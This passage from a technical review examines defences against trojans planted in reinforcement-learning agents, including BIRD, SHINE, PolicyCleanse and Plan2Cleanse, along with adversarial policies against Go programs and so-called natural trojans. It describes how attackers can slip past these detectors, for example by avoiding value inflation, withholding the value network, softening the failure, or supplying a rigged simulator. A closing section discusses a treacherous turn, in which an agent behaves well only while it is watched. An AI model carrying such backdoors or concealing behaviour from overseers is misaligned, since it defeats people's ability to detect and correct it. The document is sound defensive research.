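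The comparison put the baselines at a disadvantage. The Atari results in the main experiment come from untargeted attacks, in which the trigger makes the agent act at random, and Kiourti and colleagues had already found that Neural Cleanse fails on such agents.

A second experiment also used the triggers that *BIRD* restored, but it tested for a trojan by the size of the trigger instead of the drop in the agent's return.

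| Scenario | F1, drop in return | F1, trigger size |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| StarCraft team, COMA | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.667 | 0.263 |

With five trojaned and five clean policies, an F1 of 0.909 means the test found all five trojans and wrongly flagged one clean policy. A defender would get an F1 of 0.667 by flagging all ten policies without examining them. A test can also get 0.667 by finding four trojans and flagging three clean policies, or by finding three trojans and flagging one clean policy. None of these is a useful result for You Shall Not Pass.

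The figures for trigger size are puzzling. Chen and colleagues say that they tuned the threshold carefully and reported the best result, but a threshold high enough to flag everything would have scored 0.667, better than all three figures. The drop in return is probably the better test, but its lead is smaller than these numbers suggest.

Chen and colleagues also varied the attack on Space Invaders, training five new trojaned policies for each variation and reusing the same five clean ones. The standard attack inserted a three-by-three square trigger into 10 per cent of the training states. The F1 scores imply the following errors.

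| Variation | F1 | Trojans missed | Clean policies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 0.909 | 0 | 1 |
| Triangle | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 square | 0.833 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 × 7 square | 0.889 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% of states | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% of states | 0.889 | 1 | 0 |

*BIRD* missed 2 of 35 trojaned policies, so moderate changes in the trigger's shape and size did not defeat it. Changing the attack should not affect false alarms, because *BIRD* evaluates each policy separately. But its result for a clean policy changed in two of the seven trials, which suggests that the search can produce different results for the same policy. A defender should therefore run it several times.

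Ten policies per scenario are too few to measure error rates. If the true false alarm rate were 45 per cent, five clean policies would still all pass about one time in twenty, so a perfect score in one scenario doesn't show that false alarms are rare. Pooling the scenarios gives 45 clean policies, but one research group trained all of them to play a handful of games. A buyer's policy may come from a very different process.

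Work from outside the original group gives *BIRD* some indirect support. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues reran *BIRD* on Pong and Breakout, and the repair based on its restored triggers worked in both games.

### Triggered states need not look valuable

An attacker does not actually need to inflate the value function. Write s̃ for state s with the trigger added and a† for the planted action. The trojan works if

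$$
Q(\tilde s,a^\dagger)>Q(\tilde s,a)\quad\text{for every other action }a.
$$

*BIRD* requires V(s̃) > V(s), meaning that a triggered state must be worth more than the same state without the trigger. The agent can choose the planted action even when this condition fails, because its choice depends on how actions compare within the triggered state. For example, if the planted action is worth 0.5 in a triggered state and every alternative is worth −1, the agent will choose the planted action. But if the same state is worth 0.88 without the trigger, a search for higher value will move away from the trigger.

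Several later attacks break the link between the two conditions. The attack in *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) adjusts the rewards in triggered states so that an action's later consequences no longer count. The paper proves that, in the idealised version of the attack, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the planted action, so it cannot exceed 1. In LavaWorld, where ordinary states are worth at most 0.892, a value of 1 would still stand out slightly. In a task whose ordinary states are worth 20, the trigger would lower the agent's estimated value.

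The attack in *Adversarial Inception* keeps all rewards within the environment's natural range. The agent learns roughly the same expected return for the planted action in a triggered state as for the best action in an ordinary one, so its value function need not score triggered states above good ordinary ones.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who supplies the simulator in which the victim trains the agent, but who can neither see nor change the rewards. If the agent takes the planted action during training, the simulation continues as if the trigger had never appeared. If it takes any other action, it does worse. The planted action is therefore worth about as much as normal behaviour, so the value function again has no peak for the search to find. The resulting trojans also worked on a real wheeled robot.

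These conclusions are deduced from the theory of each attack. A real value network only approximates the values in a proof, and its errors at triggered states could still help a defender. But the large value inflation that motivated *BIRD* came from particular attacks, so a defender cannot rely on it.

The inflation argument also does not cover every attack on which Chen and colleagues tested *BIRD*. The opponent-action trojans in the three contests came from *BACKDOORL*, which trains the policy to imitate two other policies and gives no reward bonus for the planted behaviour. One of these contests, You Shall Not Pass, has the lowest score in the comparison with trigger size. Guo and colleagues search for opponent-action triggers by playing against the agent, without using the value function.

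### A missing or clean value network

The supplier can also defeat the search without changing the attack, by withholding the value network or attaching one from a clean agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities in *BIRD*.

*BIRD* needs a value network that was trained on the attacker's altered rewards, because only such a network can have learned to assign high values to triggered states. A defender could train a replacement on the agent's behavior in the clean environment, but it would learn from the actual rewards and never encounter the trigger, so it would not learn those high values.

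Agents trained by Q-learning are an exception. They choose the action with the highest Q-value, so their value function is also their policy, and a supplier cannot hand over the agent without the value function. *BIRD* is therefore more secure against this kind of evasion for these agents.

### False goals and unusual triggers

The search can also fail on a clean agent whose value function is perfectly accurate. A LavaWorld agent correctly predicts a high return when it sees the goal directly in front of it. A perturbation that adds a goal square there changes only one of the 49 squares in the agent's view, but raises the predicted return in almost every state. The agent then walks towards a goal that does not exist and earns nothing. With the earlier figures, φ would be −0.99, so the defender would flag a clean policy.

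Chen and colleagues expect a clean agent's perturbation to help the agent or have little effect, but in this example it does neither. Their results suggest such cases were uncommon in the games they tried, although the false alarms on Qbert and Space Invaders show that clean agents can fail the test. The risk of a false alarm is probably greater in tasks where a small object marks the goal.

Another problem is that the penalties steer the search away from large or scattered triggers, such as a faint pattern over the whole image. Chen and colleagues tested compact triggers (squares, circles and triangles) and name watermark-like triggers as future work. An in-distribution trigger may also depend on its surroundings, as the extra lava squares in Ashcraft and Karra's attack do. A fixed perturbation would miss this relation, so the search would have to use its ability to vary the perturbation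 with the observation.

Chen and colleagues tried to test that ability with a trigger that changed its shape and position, but they could not plant an effective one. The trigger lowered the average Space Invaders return only from 580 to 510, or to 445 when the attack targeted a single action. The test therefore doesn't show how *BIRD* would perform against an effective moving trigger.

The test is also weaker when the damage comes late or does not coincide with the trigger. *BLAST* (2025), an attack on cooperative teams, ran *BIRD* on trojaned agents in three StarCraft maps, each with three training algorithms. *BIRD* missed the trojan in seven of the nine combinations. *BLAST* attributes this to its trigger and the resulting harm not occurring together, whereas *BIRD* looks for a drop in reward while the candidate trigger is present. The experiment replaced the original threshold of −0.9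 with one based on normal fluctuations in reward, so it is not an exact measure of the original test.

### Finding the trigger by explaining failures

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from episodes in which the attack has already happened, so it does not need the value function. It assumes that the defender has no clean environment and that the agent, which sometimes fails, runs in an environment the attacker can also reach. The defender records episodes and their total rewards, then looks for the moments that caused the failures and what the agent was reacting to at those moments.

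The first step uses an existing explanation method called EDGE. It fits a model that predicts an episode's result from all its steps, roughly

$$
y\approx\sum_t w_t f_t
$$

where y is the total reward, f_t summarises step t in the context of the episode, and w_t is the weight of that step. In failed episodes, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger. This tackles the credit assignment problem directly.

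The second step looks for the part of the observation that drove the agent's actions at those steps. Yuan and colleagues multiply each feature j of the observation by a mask m_j, which is 1 with probability θ_j and 0 otherwise. They then look for the smallest mask under which the policy still chooses its original actions:

$$
\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s\odot m)\big]-\lambda R(\theta)
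$$

Here, a is the action the agent took, ⊙ multiplies the observation by the mask feature by feature, and R penalises masks that keep many features. A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so the optimisation uses a smooth approximation of it. If a trojaned LavaWorld agent walks into the lava because of a patch in one corner, that patch alone should be enough to reproduce the action, and the mask can remove everything else.

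*SHINE* averages the remaining features across the selected steps and uses the result as the restored trigger. For opponent-action triggers, it averages a sequence of steps instead. For pixel triggers, it discards any candidate that covers more than a set share of the observation, for example 5 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues used F1 scores to measure how well the restored triggers matched the real ones, with 1 being a perfect match. *SHINE* scored 0.997 or 0.998 on three Atari games, 0.936 on a StarCraft team and between 0.930 and 0.981 on the contests. The StarCraft attack used in-distribution triggers, so the method can also restore triggers that can occur naturally. Neural Cleanse scored below 0.3 on the Atari games, even though these attacks had a single target action. FeatureRE, a more recent method for classifiers, scored 0.927 to 0.962, so *SHINE*'s advantage is large partly because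 Neural Cleanse is an old baseline.

The method needs few failed episodes. On Pong, 100 failed and 900 successful episodes gave a match of 0.998, and 20 failed and 180 successful ones gave 0.978. The search took 12 hours on one graphics card. But the attacker has to cause about 20 failures before the defender can respond, which is tolerable in a video game but not in a car. The trigger was also frequent in these tests. A probability of 0.1 per step, which Yuan and colleagues call very infrequent, means about ten appearances in 100 steps.

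*SHINE* also relies on a weak assumption, that the trigger caused the failures. Clean agents fail too, and explaining an ordinary failure will identify ordinary features, such as the position of the ball in Pong. The size limit removes only some of these false triggers. Yuan and colleagues accept this because *SHINE* retrains the agent without deciding whether it is trojaned, and in their experiments retraining did clean agents little or no harm. A buyer who wants to know whether a supplier's agent is trojaned would need another method.

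Other researchers have had mixed success with *SHINE*. Chen and colleagues, in *Plan2Cleanse*, used the official code and exchanged emails with *SHINE*'s first author, but could not match the published performance on Atari. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, got good results from both *SHINE* and *BIRD* against *TrojDRL*, an attack that works through rewards. They then tried both defences on a trojan that an attacker adds by editing some of a trained policy's weights, without further training. The table gives the average return after each repair.

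| Game | *BIRD*, reward-based trojan | *BIRD*, edited weights | *SHINE*, reward-based trojan | *SHINE*, edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | 275 | 16.9 | 330 | 5.0 |
| Space Invaders | 548 | 263.5 | 545 | 190 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the agents with edited weights lost almost every point. An attacker who never changes the rewards has no reason to leave a trace in the value function, which explains why *BIRD* failed. But *SHINE* does not use the value function, and it failed just as badly. Vyas and colleagues attribute both failures to searching for the trigger in the agent's observations, and recommend examining the agent's neuron activity instead. Their results don't establish that cause, because the return would be just as low if the methods had found the trigger but failed to remove it.

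## Searching for opponent behaviour that makes a policy collapse

A defender without the value network can still look for an opponent-action trigger by controlling the opponent and trying to make the tested agent fail. PolicyCleanse does this by training an opponent with reinforcement learning, and Plan2Cleanse does it by searching through sequences of opponent actions. Both methods run in a simulator and don't need the agent's weights.

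### The game and the task

At each step t the game is in a state s_t. The tested agent acts according to its policy π, the opponent chooses an action b_t, and the two actions together determine the next state. The tested agent does not learn during the search, so from the opponent's side it is simply part of the environment. The defender therefore faces an ordinary single-player task in which the aim is to make the agent's return as low as possible. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues write the task as

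$$
\max_{b_1,\dots,b_T}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\gamma^{\,t-1}R\big(s_t,\pi(s_t),b_t\big)\ \Big|\ s_1\Big]
$$

R is the tested agent's reward and T is the length of the sequence. The formula does not include the attacker's trigger, so any sequence that makes the return collapse is a candidate, whether or not it resembles that trigger. The result depends on the starting state s₁, which can come from any point in an episode, so the defender can also look for triggers that work only in the middle of a game.

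The number of possible sequences is enormous. The simulated humanoid has 17 joints, so describing ten steps of its behaviour takes 170 continuous numbers. For the ant, which has eight joints, Chen and colleagues search sequences of 60 steps, or 480 numbers.

### Near misses also work

Opponent actions close to the trigger can also make a trojaned agent fail, which makes the search more practical. Guo, Li and Liu (2022) tested this in *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the PolicyCleanse paper, by adding random changes of increasing size to the trigger actions and running each game 1,000 times. The agent still failed after small changes, and its failure rate fell smoothly as the changes grew. A defender can therefore start by finding actions near the trigger, then use the failure rate to tell whether the search is getting closer.

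The conference version of the paper omits this experiment from its main text, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In five settings, Chen and colleagues compared 100 triggers found by Plan2Cleanse with the attacker's real one. The average distance between them was 67 to 79 per cent of the distance between the real trigger and ordinary behaviour. The triggers found by the search only roughly approximated the real one, but they still set off the trojan.

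A learned trojan can respond partially to behaviour that resembles its trigger, because a network generalises from its training examples. A trojan written as an explicit branch in the program need not do this, and a vendor can hide such a branch by offering the policy only as an online service, where the buyer never sees the code. Guo and Huang used PolicyCleanse to flag single steps and tested it on both kinds of trojan. Its AUC was between 0.62 and 0.79 for learned trojans in four games, but about 0.50 for hard-coded ones, which is no better than guessing. They attribute the failure to the lack of a learned trojan for an optimisation method to exploit. However, PolicyCleanse observes only behaviour and rewards, so a more specific explanation is that a hard-coded trojan can ignore near misses, leaving no partial response to guide the search.

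### Training a probing opponent

Guo and colleagues train a small network, the probing opponent, to set off the trojan. Each training episode has two phases. In the performing phase, the opponent acts for 40 steps for ants and 10 for humanoids. The damage takes time to show, so in the observing phase the opponent does nothing for 50 steps while the defender adds up the tested agent's rewards.

Keeping the opponent passive also helps distinguish a trojan from an ordinary defeat. A triggered agent still fails against an opponent that stands still or moves at random, whereas a competent clean agent should recover.

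The probing opponent learns by PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, to maximise

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}-\gamma^{t}R_t+\gamma^{N}B
$$

R_t is the tested agent's reward at step t, and B is a bonus if the agent collapses in the observing phase and a penalty otherwise. The early version set B to 1,000 or −1,000. With γ = 0.995 and N = 10, the bonus is worth 951 at the first step, so it easily outweighs the rewards collected along the way.

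A humanoid counts as having collapsed when it falls over. Ants are too stable for that rule, so Guo and colleagues compare the agent's total loss in the observing phase with its losses when the trojan is inactive. They count a collapse if the observed loss has an anomaly index of at least 4, calculated as in Neural Cleanse.

Each search uses one fixed random seed, which sets the starting state. The trojan activates from only about 70 per cent of starting states, so the defender repeats the search with many seeds. The early version suggested flagging an agent if more than, for example, 10 per cent of the searches find a trigger. In the conference version, one trigger is enough. The second rule is more sensitive, but it requires a very low error rate in each search. If a search on a clean agent found a false trigger once in 1,000 times, 500 searches would have a 39 per cent chance of producing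 at least one.

### How well the probing opponent worked

Guo and colleagues tested 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents in each of four contests: Run to Goal with ants, Run to Goal with humanoids, You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. Each trojaned agent had its own random trigger, 25 steps long by default. Across 500 seeds, a search of 2,000 training iterations found a working trigger at least 11.6 per cent of the time for ants and 36.6 per cent for humanoids. It never found one in a clean agent. By combining seeds, they classified every agent correctly within 2,500 iterations.

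These minimum rates include weaker trojans, which make the agent stand still or act at random instead of losing as fast as possible. In a separate test on 50 agents, three seeds were enough to find every trojan, and a single seed found about 80 per cent in three of the games. The weaker trojans take many more searches to find. At a success rate of 11.6 per cent, three independent searches find a trigger only 31 per cent of the time, and the defender needs 25 searches for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

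Even with a perfect score on 50 clean agents, the false alarm rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The clean agents may also have been unusually easy to clear. The appendix to the early version describes the clean agents in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass as feed-forward networks, while all the trojaned agents were recurrent. A feed-forward network has no memory, so it cannot keep reacting to something the opponent did 50 steps ago. Clean recurrent agents would have been a harder test in these games, as they were in Sumo.

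Guo and colleagues note that the trojaned Sumo agents were very sensitive to the opponent, and that many movements unlike normal play made them collapse. A high success rate in Sumo is therefore weaker evidence that the search works well.

The method worked on triggers of 10 to 50 steps and did better on longer ones. Longer triggers also do more damage. In the ants' race, Wang and colleagues found that the trojaned agent won 40.9 per cent of games after a five-step trigger, 16.5 per cent after 30 steps and 5 per cent after 100. An attacker who shortens the trigger to avoid detection therefore also makes it less damaging.

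### An attacker who softens the failure

An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can make the planted behaviour less abrupt. Guo and colleagues simulated such an attacker with one agent in each of four games, and all four trojans escaped detection. However, the attack became more than 19.6 per cent less effective. In every game except Run to Goal with humanoids, the trojaned agent failed only slightly more often than a clean one. It also took 14 to 59 per cent more steps to fail, which gives a human operator more time to intervene.

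The trade-off arises partly because a recurrent network gradually loses information about the trigger, so Wang and colleagues designed their planted policy to lose quickly. In the humanoid race, it lost after 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for an agent that did nothing. A policy with a longer memory might be able to fail slowly and still do serious harm. The defender could then observe for longer, but this would require more simulation and give clean agents more time to fail for ordinary reasons.

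### Searching a tree of actions

PolicyCleanse must train a new network for every seed, and gradient-based training can settle on an opponent that hinders the policy without making it collapse. Plan2Cleanse does no training and instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from Go programs. Each node of the tree is a state of the game, and each branch is an action the opponent could take there.

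In each round, the search follows promising branches down from the root, adds a new action, simulates what happens next and passes the score back up the tree. The score is the negative of the tested agent's return, so a higher score means the agent did worse.

Since a joint can take any position in a range, the search cannot list every action. Chen and colleagues divide the range into Voronoi cells, one for each action the search has already tried at a node. Each cell contains all the actions closer to its tried action than to any other. The search draws the next action from the whole range with a set probability, and otherwise from the cell of the best action so far. Every new action splits a cell, so the cells become smallest where the search has found the most damage.

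The search updates the value of an action by the rule

$$
\hat Q(s_t,b_t)\leftarrow -R_t+\gamma\max_{b'}\hat Q(s_{t+1},b')
$$

An action is thus worth its immediate damage plus the damage of the best continuation found.

In this example, the opponent moves one arm, where 0 means lowered and 1 means raised. The planted trigger is to hold the arm near 0.8 and then near 0.2. The tested agent receives all its reward after the second action, γ is 1, and a normal game gives the agent a reward of 10. The first five rounds might go as follows.

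| Round | First action | Second action | Agent's return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 10 | −10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 6 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 7 | −7 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.15 | −20 | 20 |

In rounds 1 to 3, the search chooses the first action and the simulation picks the second at random. After two rounds, the midpoint between 0.30 and 0.70 divides the range into two cells, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. The upper cell has the better score, so in round 3 the search draws 0.82 from it. The new action's cell runs from 0.76 to 1.

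From round 4, the search keeps 0.82 as the first action and varies the second. The first attempt scores −7, which leaves 0.82 with a value of −4. In round 5, the search draws 0.15 as the second action and the agent falls. The score of 20 passes up to the root, making 0.82 by far the best first action.

Many game-playing programs back up the average score, which can obscure a trigger. If seven of eight continuations score −2 and one scores 20, the average is 0.75. Backing up the maximum instead preserves the score of 20, which suits a defender who needs to find just one harmful sequence.

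However, taking the maximum also favours sequences that score highly by chance. If 1,000 harmless sequences have normally distributed scores, the highest will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Chen and colleagues therefore replay each candidate to check that it reliably causes the failure. In the example, the defender might replay the pair 0.82 and 0.15 ten times and accept it if the agent falls in eight of the replays.

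The example also shows how much the search relies on incomplete triggers having some effect. It pursued the candidate that scored 0.82 because an incomplete trigger had already lowered the return slightly. If only the full sequence had any effect, all the other scores would be alike, and the search would do no better than chance until it first found that sequence.

### Results of the tree search

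Chen and colleagues trained ten trojaned policies for each of the ant and humanoid versions of Run to Goal. They also attacked a controller in a simulated mobile network, which assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. One malicious phone plays the opponent by sending a particular sequence of signal measurements. Some of the network trojans respond to their trigger almost every time, others some of the time and others rarely.

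Chen and colleagues ran the search with 500 seeds and limited each run to 1,000 episodes. The table shows the share of runs that found a working trigger.

| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Ant | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Network, high response | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network, moderate response | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
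| Network, minimal response | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

The two methods perform about equally on the most responsive network trojans, and the tree search performs much better everywhere else. Running the same procedure on clean models produced no triggers.

The budget partly explains the gap in Humanoid, because PolicyCleanse reached about 80 per cent there in its original paper, but with 3,000 episodes. For the least responsive network trojans, a success rate of 0.121 means a defender needs 24 independent searches for a 95 per cent chance of finding the trigger, whereas three searches with Plan2Cleanse give a 98 per cent chance. These figures are calculated as if every trojan were equally hard to find, but the success rate of Plan2Cleanse in this setting has a standard deviation of 0.178, so some trojans probably need more searches.

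Plan2Cleanse finds the trigger 72 per cent of the time when the phones are far from the base station, compared with 40 per cent for PolicyCleanse. The two perform about equally when the phones are close to the station, because a strong ordinary signal hides much of the trojan's effect.

Chen and colleagues report that Plan2Cleanse needs 46 environment steps per trigger in Humanoid, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. In Ant the figures are 384 and 1,296. These are unlikely to be the numbers of steps needed to find the first trigger. A Humanoid sequence is ten steps long, so 46 steps allow fewer than five attempts, and the search has to begin with more or less random ones. Random search fails in 97 per cent of runs of 1,000 episodes, which implies about one success in 33,000 episodes. The averages more likely include many similar triggers that the search finds quickly after the first. If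 so, Plan2Cleanse is efficient at finding more triggers once it has one, but a defender should not expect to find the first in 46 steps.

Chen and colleagues also ran two tests that varied the quality of the reward signal, each with 30 seeds. In one, the agent received only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game, and the success rate stayed close to 1. In the other, they added random noise to every reward. Detection barely changed, and there were no false triggers in 100,000 episodes. At 95 per cent confidence, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 0.003 per cent per episode, or about 3 per cent per search of 1,000 episodes.

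### What random search says about the Ant benchmark

In Humanoid, random actions almost never set off the trojan, so success rates of 60.9 or 99.7 per cent must come from guiding the search. In Ant, random search succeeds 58.6 per cent of the time and PolicyCleanse 59.5 per cent, so training the probing opponent gained almost nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ant's range of movement is so limited that random behaviour often hits the trigger by accident.

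The original PolicyCleanse results did not include random search on trojaned agents. If the original ants were as easy to trigger as the ones in this comparison, three random searches would have found a trigger in 93 per cent of them. Perfect detection of trojaned ants over hundreds of seeds would then be no evidence that PolicyCleanse had learned what to search for. Plan2Cleanse still has a clear advantage in Ant, but the Humanoid and network settings are more informative tests.

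The acceptance rule could also have made Ant look easy. It compares each candidate with 500 random sequences and accepts outliers, so a few unusually bad games might pass as triggers. But if scores followed a normal distribution, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that any of 1,000 random sequences exceeded a limit of four standard deviations. The search also found no triggers in the clean model, which suggests that most of the random successes were real activations.

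### Adapting the search to image triggers

An observation trigger fits the same framework if the opponent acts by placing a patch on the screen. For Atari, Chen and colleagues reverse the procedure by removing parts of the image. They divide each frame into 49 squares, paint over one square at a time using the surrounding pixels, and check whether the agent changes its action. If only one square changes the action when painted over, that square receives a vote.

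Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 frames for each of four patch patterns, with a trigger rate of 0.1. The correct square received 44 of 62 votes for one pattern, 35 of 50 for another, 60 of 64 for a checkerboard and 14 of 15 for a plain square. A clean agent produced 18 votes, nine of them for the same square. They treat this as a negative result because the leading square did not win more than half the votes and received votes in under 1 per cent of frames. But the correct square for the plain square trigger received votes in only 1.4 per cent of frames, so the two cases are uncomfortably close.

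This version can locate only triggers that already appear in the agent's observations. The main attraction of searching over opponent actions is that it can discover triggers the attacker has not yet shown.

### What a search can miss

All of these experiments took place in simulation, where no search can find a trigger that depends on something the simulator leaves out, such as the sound of an opponent's motors. The defender must also be able to trust the simulator, because an attacker could supply it, as Rathbun and colleagues describe.

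Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tree search cannot cover every sequence and may miss rare triggers, and they recommend repeating it with different seeds. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a policy is trojaned. Suppose also that a search detects such a trojan 73.5 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. One search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a trojan to 2.9 per cent, and three independent searches that find nothing lower it to 0.2 per cent.

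Repeating the search helps only with trojans it can find. If it cannot find a fifth of all trojans, because their triggers are too long or must be matched exactly, the probability that the agent has a trojan never falls below 2.2 per cent, however often the buyer repeats the search. Nobody knows the real share, since researchers can measure success only on trojans they have planted themselves. Finding behaviour that makes the agent collapse does not prove that it has a trojan either, because an untampered agent can also have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

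Both methods look for failures that show up in the reward or trigger a hand-written rule. Chen and colleagues point out that a defender can add other kinds of harm to the reward, such as instability or safety violations, but the defender has to think of them in advance. The rule for humanoids detects falls, so it would miss a trojan that made the agent walk in circles until it lost the race.

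## Telling a planted trojan from an ordinary weakness

Networks trained without tampering also fail badly on some rare inputs, so a defender who finds an input that makes an agent fail still has to work out whether it is evidence of an attack.

### Two definitions

A trojan can be defined by its origin, as a failure that someone planted deliberately. Reese and colleagues labelled their test models this way, counting a model as trojaned if the organisers had trained a trigger into it. A trojan can also be defined by its behaviour, as a failure that a rare input reliably causes, whatever its origin. Chen and colleagues use this definition in Plan2Cleanse, where any opponent sequence that leads to a low return is a valid trigger.

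Defining a trojan by its origin matches the ordinary meaning of tampering, but the buyer cannot observe the agent's history. Buyers can test for a trojan defined by behaviour, but they would then accuse some honest suppliers of tampering. Reese and colleagues met this problem in their competition. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of image may be trojaned or just badly trained, and an adversarial example can look exactly like a trigger. They tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that planted triggers would stand out, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

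The conditions set by Kiourti and colleagues imply a compromise definition, in which a trojan is a failure that comparable clean agents do not share.

### Opponents that defeat untampered agents

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to beat honestly trained agents in simulated contests. The original agents had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each new opponent trained for only 20 million steps, had no access to the original agent's weights, and earned a reward only for winning.

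In You Shall Not Pass, the victim has to run past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the victim in 47 per cent of games. The new opponent stopped it in 86 per cent, although it only lay on the ground in contorted positions. Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent's position from the victim by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The victim won 99 per cent of these games against the same opponent, so its earlier losses came from what it observed, not from a physical obstacle.

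The untampered runner's win rate fell from 53 to 14 per cent, a larger fall than the trigger caused in the trojaned *BACKDOORL* agent in the same game. The size of the fall therefore does not distinguish a planted trojan from an ordinary weakness.

Opponents that moved at random or went limp won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner. This may help explain why PolicyCleanse, which has the opponent act briefly and then stay passive, found no triggers in clean agents.

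Untampered agents also differed in how vulnerable they were. In humanoid Sumo, one victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle an opponent that knelt in the centre of the ring. Opponents trained against two other victims won 62 and 45 per cent of their games. A defender who compared the first victim with the third could mistake ordinary variation between training runs for tampering.

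### The weakness in Go programs

The simulated humanoids were not very skilled, so their failures might have reflected poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested a much stronger agent, KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They trained an attacker against it by querying its network without seeing the weights. The attacker leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and overlook that the group is about to be captured. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play, yet amateur players can beat this attacker.

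*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from known attacks to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other over nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's.

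| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

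The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But it had used less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on training its victim. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing power, though new variants kept working. KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. According to *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, these misread complicated fights less often. But the earlier transformer's 78 per cent loss rate suggests that changing the architecture alone will not remove the weakness.

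KataGo has a trojan under the behavioural definition but not under the definition based on origin, because its flaw arose in ordinary training. It also has no trojan under the comparative definition, since the attack works on several other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. However, this result depends on how the defender makes the comparison. The original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against the vision transformer when the transformer searched 512 positions per move. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78 per cent, even when the transformer searched far more positions. Testing the transformer with only the original attack would have suggested that the flaw was largely peculiar to KataGo.

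### Weaknesses learned from ordinary data

Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojan" for a harmful shortcut that a model learns from untampered data. For example, a classifier of aerial photographs may learn to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could then disguise a military base by building a pitch on it. The adversary would be exploiting a weakness they did not plant, so it is not a trojan by origin.

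They first looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models. Many had gone through unusually strong adversarial training, which is meant to make a network resist small changes to its input. The detectors may have worked poorly on models trained this way, so a wrong verdict does not prove that a model has an exploitable flaw.

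In a more direct test, researchers optimised patches to make clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. After they excluded patches that reproduced the effect of a planted trigger, the success rates for clean and trojaned models were similar. The remaining small patches, which covered 5 to 15 per cent of the sign, worked less than 80 per cent of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked.

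Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural weaknesses did not distort the competition's results. In their executive summary, however, they warn that natural trojans make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion, for small patches on image classifiers. The gap in reliability is partly due to the organisers' choice to plant triggers that almost never failed. If an attacker accepted a 70 per cent success rate, the planted trigger would fall within the range of natural ones.

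The report also has a chapter on natural trojans in language models, which describes them as harder to detect than planted ones. Its experiments cover only planted triggers, so they provide no evidence for that comparison.

### Concealed behaviour that did not arise by itself

An agent might also learn to hide bad behaviour without anyone planting that behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well while people can stop it, then pursues a different aim once they cannot. From the outside, this would look like a trojan whose trigger is the absence of oversight.

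Reese and colleagues tried to produce such a turn in simple environments. A signal or another agent served as the observer, and the rewards favoured misbehaving when the observer could not intervene. Ordinary training did not produce one, but the researchers could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or having the agent imitate examples.

The account is brief and gives no success rates or number of attempts. The failure may mean only that these small agents did not discover the rewarded strategy, so it is weak evidence about more capable agents. The successful planting shows that the networks could represent the behaviour.

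A spontaneous turn would also have been hard to classify under the definition by origin. The designers would have chosen rewards that favoured concealment but would not have specified a trigger or trained the agent on examples of the turn. Whether someone "put it there" would then depend on what the designers intended, which cannot be determined from the finished policy.

### Signs that might separate the two

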